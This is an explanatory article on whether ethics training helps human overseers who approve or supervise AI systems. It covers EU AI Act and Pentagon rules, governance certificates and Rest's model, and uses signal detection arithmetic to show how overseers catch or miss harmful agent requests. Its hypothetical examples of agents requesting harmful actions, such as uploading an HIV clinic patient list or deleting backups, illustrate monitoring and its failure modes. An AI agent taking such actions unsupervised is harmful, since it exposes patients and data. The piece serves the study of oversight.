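# Does ethics training make human overseers of AI systems decide better?

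## Who oversees AI systems and what training they are asked to have

A human overseer of an AI system is a person responsible for approving, checking, correcting or stopping it. Hospitals, banks, police forces, armies and software companies all have such people, usually under other job titles, and lawmakers have begun to set rules on how employers should choose and prepare them. A common proposal is to train overseers in ethics, or to require them to hold a licence or certificate that covers it. This assumes that a person who takes the course will approve fewer harmful systems, or stop more harmful actions, than the same person would have without it.

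Few researchers have tested whether ethics training improves the decisions of people who oversee AI systems. Many more have tested ethics courses on scientists, business students, police officers, financial advisers and soldiers. How far those results apply to overseers of AI depends on what the overseers have to do.

### Approving a system and supervising an agent

Deployment approval is the decision whether to release an AI system or allow a given use of it. The US military has an unusually explicit procedure for this. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it before it is fielded, with a few classes of weapon exempt. The officials at the second stage are two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs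 of Staff. They must verify seven points, including that the weapon has performed reliably under realistic conditions, that trained operators can switch its functions on and off, and that lawyers have finished their review.

Agent supervision is a different job. An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things, and its supervisor watches it work and allows, refuses or halts those actions. A programmer whose coding agent asks permission before deleting files is doing agent supervision. The directive covers a similar military task. Some defensive weapons select and engage incoming threats without waiting for an order, but an operator stands by and can break off the engagement.

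The Pentagon's officials can read test reports for weeks, send a question back to the engineers and ask for another trial. The programmer gives each request a few seconds, and the operator of a missile-defence system must decide before the missile arrives. The number of decisions also differs. A senior official might rule on a handful of weapons in a year, each unlike the last, while a busy programmer can face a hundred requests in a day, of which perhaps one should be refused.

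Feedback is poor in both jobs. An official who approves a bad system may not find out for years, by which time many other people will have contributed to whatever went wrong. The programmer learns about a deleted folder within minutes but may not learn about a leaked password for months. Neither learns much from refusing, because blocking a system or command doesn't show whether it would have caused harm.

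A course could help approvers and supervisors in different ways, because an approver can work through the course notes while making a decision, whereas a supervisor has to rely on habit. Supervision is also easier to study. Two hundred supervisors making a hundred decisions each give a researcher twenty thousand decisions to count, while a panel of three officials gives almost none. Experiments will therefore tend to resemble supervision, and anyone who wants to know about approval will have to argue by analogy with it.

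### Ethics, law, AI literacy and credentials

Proposals to "train" overseers often conflate ethics training, legal training, AI literacy training and credentials. *Ethics training* is instruction meant to improve how people notice, judge or act on moral matters in their work. For a bank employee who reviews recommendations from an AI system that scores loan applications, it would have her ask whether it is fair to mark applicants down for their neighbourhood, and what she owes to someone she turns away. *Legal training* would cover which characteristics the law forbids a lender to use and what explanation an applicant can demand. *AI literacy training* covers what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to check them. She might learn that scores become unreliable for applicants unlike those in the system's training data, and how to spot such applicants. A *credential* is a licence or certificate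 for passing a course or examination in any of these subjects or a mixture of them.

Real courses mix these kinds of training, so it is hard to tell which one produced a result. If the employee decides better because she learned when the scores tend to be wrong, that is evidence for AI literacy training, even if the bank advertised the day as an ethics workshop.

### What the rules require

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Pentagon's directive asks for ethics instruction. Both ask for training of other kinds.

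The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them in their work. Its strictest requirements concern high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. An ethics course would do little for most of these abilities, and several depend more on the interface than on the person. Agent Liability EU, a compliance blog, gives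 the example of a worker who must go through three levels of management before anyone can halt the system, and so lacks effective oversight of it.

Article 26(2), reprinted from the official consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article sets no syllabus, minimum hours or test, so each deployer must judge what is necessary, and one that believes in ethics courses could decide to require one. Only the employer can grant authority and support, and a well-trained overseer who lacks them still cannot stop anything.

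Article 4 reaches much further, to the staff of every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote it. Firms used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission had wanted to drop the duty on firms, and the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this softer form. The legislators said that a strict duty would not suit every kind of firm and that compliance was a burden, particularly for small ones. They cited no evidence on whether AI literacy training improves decisions.

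The Act's definition of AI literacy, which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, is the part of these articles closest to ethics. It covers the skills and knowledge for "informed deployment" of AI systems, as well as "awareness about the opportunities and risks of AI and possible harm it can cause". A teacher could cover "possible harm" with a fair amount of ethics, or equally well with a list of known technical failures.

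German guidance leaves the choice of training to firms. In *AI literacy*, the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains that Article 4 requires neither a standard course nor outside certification. It suggests content in three stages and lists ethics in the third, as one possible focus of role-specific training alongside technical and legal ones, but it calls the list neither binding nor exhaustive. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care if harm results, and advises firms to keep good records of what they have done. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, expects compliance to mean documented training and awareness programmes, not certification of individual competence. Firms therefore have a strong reason to record that a course took place and a weaker one to find out whether it worked, though the Bundesnetzagentur does recommend regular evaluation.

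Article 4 applies already. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not, because the European Union postponed them in the same regulation:

- to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, which include hiring and law enforcement;
- to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

High-risk systems already in use by those dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. So no European deployer yet has the Act's specific duty to use trained overseers, and employers designing courses now are doing so ahead of the deadline.

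The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The American directive is more informative about these systems. It calls for AI literacy training, in the terms used above, and adds a legal standard. The military departments must certify that operators "have been trained in system capabilities, doctrine, and TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures). The training is meant to ensure that operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and handle the weapon in accordance with the law of war, the rules that protect civilians and prisoners. A companion clause calls for regular review of the training, so that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works, and its limits, under realistic conditions.

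The directive requires the design and use of AI in weapons to be consistent with the Department of Defense's five AI Ethical Principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). But officials apply these principles mainly by writing testable requirements for the machines, and no clause provides for teaching the principles to operators. The directive also doesn't mention any training for the senior officials who give the approvals, though it does provide for certifying the people who test the weapons.

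These clauses date from January 2023 and may not last. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank paper on military software. A defence bill pending in Congress calls for human judgement but does not specify what that would involve. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the bill's provisions: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." The provisions that NOTUS describes concern incident reports and the sharing of safety tests with Congress.

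### Certificates in AI governance

No law described here requires AI overseers to hold a certificate, but professional bodies sell them, and an employer who wants proof of "competence" may well ask for one. The IAPP, which began as an association of privacy professionals, offers the title of Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. The multiple-choice exam covers the basics of AI and its risks, relevant laws and standards, and the governance of AI during development and use. The syllabus includes principles such as fairness and transparency. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, offers a more specialised certificate, Advanced in AI Audit, for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Its exam covers AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and the tools and techniques for auditing them.

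Both examinations are closer to the work of an approver, who reads documentation and judges whether a process was sound, than to that of a supervisor. A candidate can pass without ever having had to interrupt a running agent. No published study seems to compare the approvals or refusals of certificate holders with those of colleagues without one. The certificates are therefore evidence of what a person knew on the day of the examination, which has some value to an employer but doesn't show how well that person makes decisions.

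### What would count as deciding better

The best-known scheme for evaluating training, which the American researcher Donald Kirkpatrick introduced in 1959, sorts outcomes into four levels: participants' reactions, learning, behaviour and results. For ethics training it helps to split "learning" further, because studies of ethics courses often measure some kinds of learning but not behaviour or results.

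| Level | What the researcher records | Example for people who supervise AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether participants liked the course | "Would you recommend this course?" |
| Knowledge | Correct answers about its content | A quiz on which actions need a second approval |
| Moral reasoning | How participants justify a judgement about a written dilemma | A score on the Defining Issues Test, in which people rank the considerations that matter to a dilemma |
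| Stated intention | What participants say they would do | "Would you halt the agent if your manager wanted the job finished?" |
| Conduct | What participants did | Harmful and harmless actions they stopped, in a simulation or at work |
| Results | What happened to other people | Data leaks, wrongly refused loans, injuries |

Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. A supervisor can know the rule, reason well about it, intend to follow it, and still click "allow" on a request that breaks it when that request is the ninetieth of the afternoon. Stated intentions are especially weak evidence, since anyone who has just taken an ethics course knows which answer the questioner hopes for. Conduct and results are the levels that matter for whether overseers decide better. Serious harm is rare enough that a single employer may see one case in several years, so conduct is usually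 the best available measure.

Measures of overseers' conduct can mislead if they count only the harmful actions that overseers stop. Suppose a supervisor faces 100 requests, of which 5 are harmful. Before a course, she stops 3 of the harmful requests and 5 of the 95 harmless ones. Afterwards, she stops 4 of the harmful requests and 24 of the harmless ones. A study that counted only harmful requests would show an improvement from 60% to 80%, but she may simply have become more suspicious of everything. Her employer, now dealing with nearly five times as many needless stoppages, may soon switch off the permission requests. A useful study counts both kinds of error. For deployment approval, that means giving reviewers some files with planted defects and some without, so that the researchers know the right answers in advance.

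### Effect sizes and study designs

Researchers compare courses measured on different scales by converting the results into an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of scores) within the groups.

Imagine 200 supervisors, half of whom take a course. Each then reviews the same simulated log, which contains 20 harmful actions. The trained group stops 13 of them on average and the untrained group 12, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 4. Then

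*d* = (13 − 12) / 4 = 0.25.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained supervisor does better than about 60% of the untrained ones, and a randomly chosen trained supervisor will outscore a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time. By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but these labels don't reflect the stakes. Stopping one more harmful action in every twenty could be well worth a day's training if the actions are bank transfers, but hardly worth it if they are misfiled emails.

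An effect of this size is hard to detect. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around an observed effect of 0.25 runs from about −0.03 to 0.53, so the result is compatible with no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.25, a researcher needs roughly 250 people per group. A small pilot study that finds "no significant difference" therefore hasn't shown that a course is useless. Because *d* has no units, it is also easy to forget which outcome it describes. The same course might produce a *d* of 0.8 on a quiz and 0.1 on conduct.

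The most common design in this field tests people before and after a course, with no comparison group. Suppose the trained supervisors in the example had stopped 11 harmful actions before the course. Going from 11 to 13 gives a *d* of 0.5, twice the figure above. But if the untrained group also started at 11 and reached 12 without the course, half of the apparent gain has nothing to do with the training. Everyone may have been quicker the second time through the simulation, or a well-publicised accident may have made the whole office more careful. Managers also tend to send people on courses after a bad month, and the next month is usually closer to normal with or without training.

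The choice of formula can make the effect in such a study look even larger. Some researchers divide the average gain by the spread of the individual gains, which is smaller than the spread of the scores when people keep roughly the same rank from one test to the next. If the correlation between the two tests is 0.8, the spread of the gains in this example is about 2.5, and the same two-point rise in the supervisors' scores gives a *d* of 0.79.

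A comparison group removes much of this if its members resemble the people who took the course. When people volunteer for the course, the two groups often differ. Someone who pays for their own AI governance certificate was probably already more careful than their colleagues, so finding that certificate holders make fewer mistakes would be weak evidence that the certificate helped. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the training at random, and with enough people the groups start out alike in care, experience and everything else. If colleagues would pass on what they learned, researchers can randomise whole teams instead, though this requires more people.

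Employers and licensing bodies rarely agree to assign ethics training by lottery, so researchers look for rule changes that altered training for some people but not for similar others, such as the change to the ethics content of the exam for US investment advisers. Case reports of failed oversight can reveal causes nobody had thought to test, but they cannot show how often a trained overseer would have done better. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many studies, so if most of them compared quiz scores before and after training, it gives a precise average of quiz gains.

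Even a randomised trial's result depends on when the researchers test people. A test on the afternoon of the course, with the instructor still in the room, shows only what people can do then. The decision that matters may come eight months later, when a deadline is close and the AI agent has been right every day since the course.

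## How a bad oversight decision arises and which causes ethics training could reach

An overseer who lets a harmful action through may not have seen the harm. Or she may have seen it but thought it acceptable, or wanted to stop the action but lacked the nerve or the authority. Ethics training could plausibly help with some of these failures and can do nothing about others, so its value depends on which are common.

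### Rest's four components of moral action

In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest proposed that moral behavior has four psychological components. People have to notice the moral side of a situation, meaning what they could do and whom it would affect. They have to judge which action is right, and be motivated to put that action ahead of their other goals. Finally, they have to carry it through, which takes persistence and skill.

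Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule appointments, and the agent requests approval to upload a patient list to an outside mailing service so that it can send reminders. The supervisor has to notice that the upload raises an ethical question, because the list shows who attends the HIV clinic. She has to judge whether fewer missed appointments would justify the exposure. If she decides they wouldn't, she has to care more about protecting the patients than about meeting her manager's Friday deadline for clearing the backlog. Then she has to refuse, explain why, and keep refusing when her manager pressures her in person.

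The same components take a different form in deployment approval. A panel member reading the test report on a diagnostic system has to notice that the testers included few elderly patients, and judge whether the higher error rate for those patients is acceptable. Motivation means wanting to protect those patients more than to launch on schedule. Carrying through may mean casting the only vote against approval.

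A failure in any component can spoil the decision. Bebeau (2008), in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, points out that even someone with a fully developed professional identity will sometimes miss a moral problem or fail to act on it effectively. Improving one component therefore does little while the others stay weak. As an invented illustration, a supervisor who managed each of the four 80% of the time, independently, would act well in 41% of cases, and a course that raised her judging to 95% would bring that to only 49%. (Rest thought the components influence one another, so real people won't follow this arithmetic exactly.)

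Ethics courses have mostly taught people to notice ethical problems and judge what is right. Pappas and Berne describe this pattern in engineering schools, which usually teach ethics through professional codes, case studies and debates (*Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*). In an earlier review, *The defining issues test and the four component model*, Bebeau found that most studies of ethics in professional education measured only moral judgement.

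Moral judgement predicts behaviour, but weakly. Pappas and Berne estimate that it explains roughly 10 to 15% of the variation in behaviour, which corresponds to a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.4. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, a course that raised moral judgement by half a standard deviation would shift behaviour by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

Some courses do have students practise carrying through a decision. In Giving Voice to Values, the teacher assumes that students already know the right thing to do and has them script and rehearse what they would say, with coaching from classmates. This seems closer to what the hospital supervisor needs than another debate about privacy. But Pappas and Berne, who use the approach themselves, also argue that silence in a hierarchy is often a rational response to the penalties for speaking up. A supervisor could learn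 exactly what to say and still conclude, correctly, that saying it would damage her career.

### Causes that are not moral

Rest's scheme works best for someone who already has the facts. The hospital supervisor may never consider a moral question, because the request on her screen shows only a file called "contacts_v2" and a server address.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an overseer can monitor an AI system only if the relevant information is available and she detects it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she also needs authority, skill, an accurate picture of the situation, willingness to act and a workable way to do so. Only willingness is directly a matter of ethics, although interpretation also involves moral judgment when the question is whether an output is fair.

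Attention is a particular problem in agent supervision. People are bad at long stretches of passive watching, and they get worse at it when the system is reliable. If an agent's last two thousand requests were harmless, skimming the next one is usually a sensible use of time. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make this point about automation bias in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, and add that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

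An attentive supervisor may still lack the technical understanding to realise that a command she has read will delete the backups. Gaube and colleagues warn that working with AI can erode the expertise that oversight requires, since people who no longer do a task get little practice at recognising a bad result.

Lack of time can also lead to bad decisions. A supervisor who gave two minutes to each of a hundred requests a day would spend more than three hours on them. If the employer hasn't allowed for that, or sets productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, supervisors will approve requests quickly however much ethics training they have had. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, draws on psychological research to make a similar point. The design of the system contributes to automation bias, but so do individual, motivational, organisational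 and contextual factors, which the employer controls.

Moral causes can't be fully separated from other causes. A supervisor who cares about the patients might open "contacts_v2" before approving the upload. Ethics training could therefore improve detection indirectly by making people try harder, though only as far as their time and knowledge allow.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, started from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

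- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and follow through. Someone who is badly short of sleep may not meet this condition, nor may someone whose job is so dull that no normal person could stay alert.
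- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others.

Ethics training is most directly relevant to fitting intentions. The paper's extreme case is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A course seems unlikely to reform him. A more ordinary case is an HR manager who must check an AI system's shortlist for unfairness and also invite only the strongest candidates to interview. A course might help her see that these duties can conflict, although giving them to two people would remove the conflict.

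Ethics training could also provide part of the epistemic access overseers need, because an overseer who doesn't know the relevant moral or cultural norms will miss some risks. It might strengthen self-control against pressure from colleagues, but it would do little against fatigue, and it cannot give overseers the causal power to intervene.

Sterz and colleagues write that training could in principle serve all four conditions, but they mean training of every kind. Their main example is practice with a system's errors, which is AI literacy training in the terms used here. They also describe how an employer can unintentionally undermine good intentions by requiring overseers to file a report each time they override an output, since some will then leave a bad output alone to avoid justifying themselves.

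The conditions come from conceptual analysis, so we can't tell from them how often each one fails in practice. Specialists still largely accept them. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues keep all four in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, and describe training, design and organisation as things that make them possible. On this account, an overseer who cannot stop the system isn't morally responsible for the harm, and an employer who sends her on an ethics course and later blames her for an accident is using her as a scapegoat.

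### Oversight as signal detection

Epistemic access comes in degrees, and signal detection theory can be used to measure an important part of it. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people detect faint signals, such as a quiet tone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who check AI systems for errors and unfairness.

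In this theory, every request leaves the overseer with some level of suspicion. Harmful requests look more suspicious on average, but some look innocent, and some harmless ones look alarming. The simplest version assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each kind of request. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. (It differs from the effect size *d*.) At a sensitivity of 0, the overseer is guessing. If she saw one harmful and one harmless request side by side, she would pick out the harmful one about 86% of the time at a sensitivity of 1.5, and about 92% at 2.0. The *threshold* is the level of suspicion at which she refuses.

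Let *t* be the threshold, measured from the centre of the harmless curve, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Then

share of harmless requests refused (the false alarm rate) = 1 − Φ(*t*)

share of harmful requests refused = Φ(*d*′ − *t*).

In this illustrative example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. An overseer with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a false alarm rate of 5% has a threshold of 1.645. She catches Φ(1.5 − 1.645), or 44%, of the harmful requests, which is about 4.4 of the 10, and wrongly refuses about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. The table compares her current performance with how she would perform after a course that only made her more suspicious, and after one that only made her better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

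| | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Harmful requests caught (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 | 5% | 4.4 | about 50 | 94.5% |
| Lower threshold only | 1.5 | 15% | 6.8 | about 149 | 84.8% |
| Higher sensitivity only | 2.0 | 5% | 6.4 | about 50 | 94.7% |

As with the supervisor described earlier, counting only the harmful requests caught would favour the course in suspicion, even though that course tripled the wrong refusals. The share of correct decisions is no better a guide, because an overseer who approved everything would score 99%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, points out that accuracy can change either because a judge tells cases apart better or because the judge has become more suspicious. By the formulas above, the earlier supervisor's sensitivity fell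 from about 1.9 to 1.5 after her course, but five harmful requests are far too few to be sure of the drop.

More suspicion can still be worthwhile. The lower threshold in the table catches 2.4 more harmful requests but wrongly refuses 99 more harmless ones, or about 42 for each extra catch. That is a good trade if the harmful requests are fraudulent bank transfers and a wrong refusal delays someone by a minute. But a manager might get much the same result by telling everyone to refuse when in doubt, which is cheaper than a course.

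One experiment gives a reason to expect ethics training to affect the threshold more than sensitivity. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught participants a rule for deciding which employees deserved a raise, then had them screen a panel's decisions and flag those that might be biased. Participants flagged denied raises more readily than granted ones. Depending on the analysis, the harm of a denial shifted the threshold by 0.24 to 0.47 units, and sensitivity by only 0.07. When other participants made the pay decisions themselves, they leaned towards granting raises when in doubt, which may explain much of the shift. Nobody in these studies took an ethics course, and the harm varied between decisions, not between groups of people. Still, if thinking about harm mainly makes people readier to object, a course that dwells on harm may do the same.

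Other kinds of training may well raise sensitivity. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, in which games and videos prepared people to recognise manipulative content. The training made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news. This contradicts an earlier re-analysis of far fewer experiments, in which players had only become readier to call any news false (Stafford, *Helping people spot misinformation*). Other pooled analyses have also found only a shift in threshold, so the question remains open. These experiments taught people to recognise a particular kind of bad content, which makes them closer to AI literacy training than to ethics training.

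When the concern is unfairness, someone has to choose a standard before anyone can say which outputs are errors, as Langer and colleagues stress. A bank might want its loan system to approve the same share of applicants from two neighbourhoods, or to make mistakes equally often in both, and an output that meets one standard can violate the other. Once the bank has chosen, ethics training could raise an employee's sensitivity by teaching her the standard, so that she can spot violations she previously had no way of recognising.

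### The case for ethics training

Overseers must make decisions that technical knowledge doesn't settle. An engineer can measure how often a diagnostic system misses cancers in elderly patients, but whether that rate is acceptable, given the benefits to everyone else, is a moral question. An overseer with no practice in such questions may answer them inconsistently, or without realizing that she is making a moral judgment.

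There is some reason to think people can learn to agree on these decisions. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) describe a US commission on research with human subjects whose 11 members agreed on specific cases but could not agree on the principles that justified their judgements. A course that works through realistic cases may therefore help a panel of approvers more than lectures on moral theory would.

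Overseers also come under pressure to approve, and resisting it takes courage. An approver who finds a serious defect a week before launch may understand the defect perfectly well and still feel this pressure. In signal detection terms, pressure raises her threshold for refusing. Suppose it lowers the false alarm rate of the overseer in the worked example from 5% to 1%. She then catches 2.0 harmful requests instead of 4.4, even though she is just as able to recognise them. Training that strengthened her resolve could bring the number back to 4.4, but she would also wrongly refuse about 40 more requests.

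This argument fits deployment approval better than agent supervision. Because approvers have more time, lapses of attention should matter less, and contested judgements and pressure should matter more. A single bad approval can also affect everyone who later uses the system.

### The case against

Most oversight errors are probably failures to detect, especially in supervision. Before training, the overseer in the worked example misses 5.6 of the 10 harmful requests because they don't look suspicious enough to her. If pressure has raised her threshold for refusing, courage can lower it again, but it can't help her tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To catch 9 of the 10 through suspicion alone, she would have to refuse about 410 harmless requests, which no employer would tolerate for long.

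Most overseers presumably want to prevent harm already, so a course meant to improve their intentions has little to improve. It also takes up hours they could spend practising on faulty outputs. It might do damage if graduates become overconfident, or if feeling virtuous makes them more willing to behave badly afterwards, an effect known as moral licensing.

The two cases lead to different predictions, which experiments and case reports can test:

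| Test | If most bad decisions have moral causes | If most are failures to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden technical faults, no pressure to approve | A small gain from ethics training, through greater effort | No gain, or more refusals of harmful and harmless actions alike |
| Obvious harm, with a manager pressing for approval | A clear gain | Little gain, because most untrained overseers refuse too |
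| Ethics training against AI literacy training of equal length | Ethics training does at least as well | AI literacy training does clearly better |
| Questions to overseers about harmful actions they approved | Many had noticed the harm | Most had not |

Both could be true, in different jobs. Good results from ethics training in approval panels would be weak evidence about its effect on programmers who click through a hundred requests a day, and vice versa.

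The last test in the table may be unreliable, because an overseer who has approved something harmful has a reason to say she never noticed. Researchers would do better to have overseers rate the risk of each request before deciding on it. If an overseer rated a request as high-risk but approved it anyway, that would suggest a failure of motivation or courage, as long as she had the authority to refuse. A low rating on a harmful request would suggest that she failed to detect the harm.

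## Pilot studies of ethics courses for people who build and review AI

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether ethics training changes the real approvals or refusals of people who oversee AI systems. Researchers have run a few pilot workshops, a larger number of surveys of computing students, and a handful of studies with a comparison group. The workshops teach the material closest to oversight work, but they have the weakest study designs, so they are mainly useful for showing what reviewers find hard.

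### Workshops for reviewers and overseers

In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) describe training specifically for human oversight. They adapted it from the way early monastic communities made decisions together, and it includes no lectures on right and wrong. Participants read about an AI application, write down its risks, and choose the one they consider most serious. They do the same with recommendations for reducing the risks. Each person then reads their choices aloud, without explaining them, while the others take notes. Afterwards, each person picks one recommendation that somebody else made. In the full version, small groups then agree on a shortlist.

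Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots in 2024. The first was a four-hour session with 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan. The other two used a shortened, 90-minute version of the exercise, one with 20 people at a workshop on AI ethics and one with 15 students.

The setting of the Milan session was fairly similar to that of a deployment approval. The company was testing an AI assistant that answered employees' questions from internal documents, and planned to give it to everyone if a month-long trial with 11 managers went well. The participants largely agreed that a multidisciplinary committee should monitor the tool's quality, and the company used a report of the session in its further development.

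Only the Milan group filled in a questionnaire, rating the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection. These scores measure satisfaction, the weakest of the outcomes described earlier. The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether participants had missed important risks. Crafa and Scantamburlo conclude that the exercises can strengthen people's ability to identify key issues, but they didn't measure that ability, and they admit that the effect on participants is hard to measure.

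The written comments are more interesting than the scores. One participant wrote that the desire to prove the tool useful was "sometimes very heavy and prevents one from thinking about risks or alternatives". Another said that ethical ways of working often clash with the way the company does business. Some worried about having more senior people present. These comments describe the pressure to approve, which is the best argument for ethics training. An exercise that exposes this pressure before a launch might be worth half a day even if it doesn't change anyone's character.

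In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) piloted a more procedural course with far more people. They held eleven sessions for 432 participants between April and October 2026. The participants included 39 experts from the European Commission's ethics appraisal scheme, 62 members of research ethics committees, and 15 AI researchers and engineers. Most of the rest were students. The experts and committee members are the most relevant here because they already review projects in their work.

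Each session lasted three hours, about half of it spent on a group exercise with four steps:

1. Use a checklist to find the ethical problems in a project, and select the most serious.
2. Match each problem to one of seven requirements from an EU assessment list, such as transparency or human oversight.
3. Choose up to eight practical measures from a long list.
4. Look for conflicts, such as audit logs that improve accountability but expose private data.

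Reviewers worked on fictional proposals, including an AI companion for families with children. Engineers had to improve a self-driving taxi service after two incidents. In one, a taxi blocks an ambulance at a hospital entrance for two minutes before a remote operator moves it.

Prégent and Grinbaum had no comparison group and didn't measure learning, but they recorded what participants found difficult. Participants readily raised ethical questions about a project but struggled to find measures that would help. They found conflicts between requirements even harder. Reviewers tended to choose dozens of measures and had trouble judging which were feasible. Engineers sometimes focused on one technical fault and overlooked everything else.

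Beginners tended to draw all-or-nothing conclusions. Some argued that a system with a risk of bias should never be used, others that patients who trust their doctor need not worry about a system the doctor calls safe. In signal detection terms, the first group had a very low threshold for objecting and the second a very high one, and neither did much to distinguish good systems from bad ones.

Participants' professions also affected what they noticed. Lawyers looked first at privacy and discrimination, while many engineers started with technical robustness. An employer who wants an approval panel to notice more kinds of problem might therefore do as well to choose members from different professions as to send a panel from a single profession on a course.

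These are informal observations by the course's designers. Still, if they are typical, reviewers need less help recognising that AI raises ethical problems than deciding which problems are serious and what would fix them. Those decisions take technical knowledge as well as moral judgement.

### Before-and-after surveys of students

The most impressive numbers in this field are for awareness. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) put 45 science and engineering undergraduates into groups of three, each with three AI discussants and an AI facilitator. One discussant emphasised care for marginalised people, another emphasised duties and principles, and the third emphasised practicality. For about an hour, the students played the engineers of a contact lens that records what its wearer sees. They listed the people it would affect, wrote imaginary reviews from those people's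 points of view, identified problems, and proposed solutions.

Before and after the session, the students rated themselves on eight statements, such as "I can identify potential ethical problems that could arise in technology projects." Their ratings rose for awareness of ethical issues (*d* = 1.43) and reasoning about consequences (*d* = 1.28). By comparison, *Review of instructional approaches in ethics education* gives a pooled effect of 0.31 for general discussion training in other fields.

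There are several reasons to discount these gains. The students answered the second survey straight after spending an hour listing ethical problems, which would make anyone feel more able to do it. The survey also measured how they rated their own ability, and that may have little to do with how many problems they would find in a new product. The formula may also have made the effect look larger. If the researchers divided the average gain by the spread of the gains, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8, the effect size of 1.43 would fall to about 0.9 under the more usual formula, which divides by the spread of the scores.

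Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and no later follow-up. They argue that a fair comparison is hard to set up because removing the AI discussants would also change the size of the group. This makes it difficult to measure what the AI discussants add. To test whether the session as a whole works, researchers would only need to compare it with an hour spent on something else and then have both groups look for the problems in an unfamiliar design.

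The AI discussants also agreed with almost everything the students said. Students sent 59 of their 74 questions (about 80%) to the AI discussants, compared with the 60% expected if they had chosen among the other participants at random. In interviews, they said this was less awkward than questioning another person. This probably made the sessions pleasant, but overseers need practice with that awkwardness because they may have to refuse a manager's request.

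Universities have produced many more surveys of ethics modules, short lessons that lecturers add to ordinary computing courses. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes Harvard's pilot, which relied on student feedback. In every course, more than 80% of the students found the sessions interesting. Later studies have mostly measured attitudes. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from modules at Northeastern University, but warns that the approach's popularity has grown faster than the evidence that it works.

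The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises three studies from the University of Toronto. In 2022, Diane Horton and colleagues found that two modules increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in identifying and raising ethical issues. In 2023, they reported that more modules were not necessarily better, and that a modest number spread over a degree might be enough to sustain these attitudes. In 2024, they asked students who had gone on to work placements whether the modules had helped them there, and the answers were encouraging. Of the computing studies, this one comes closest to measuring conduct, but it relies on students' own accounts of what they noticed and why.

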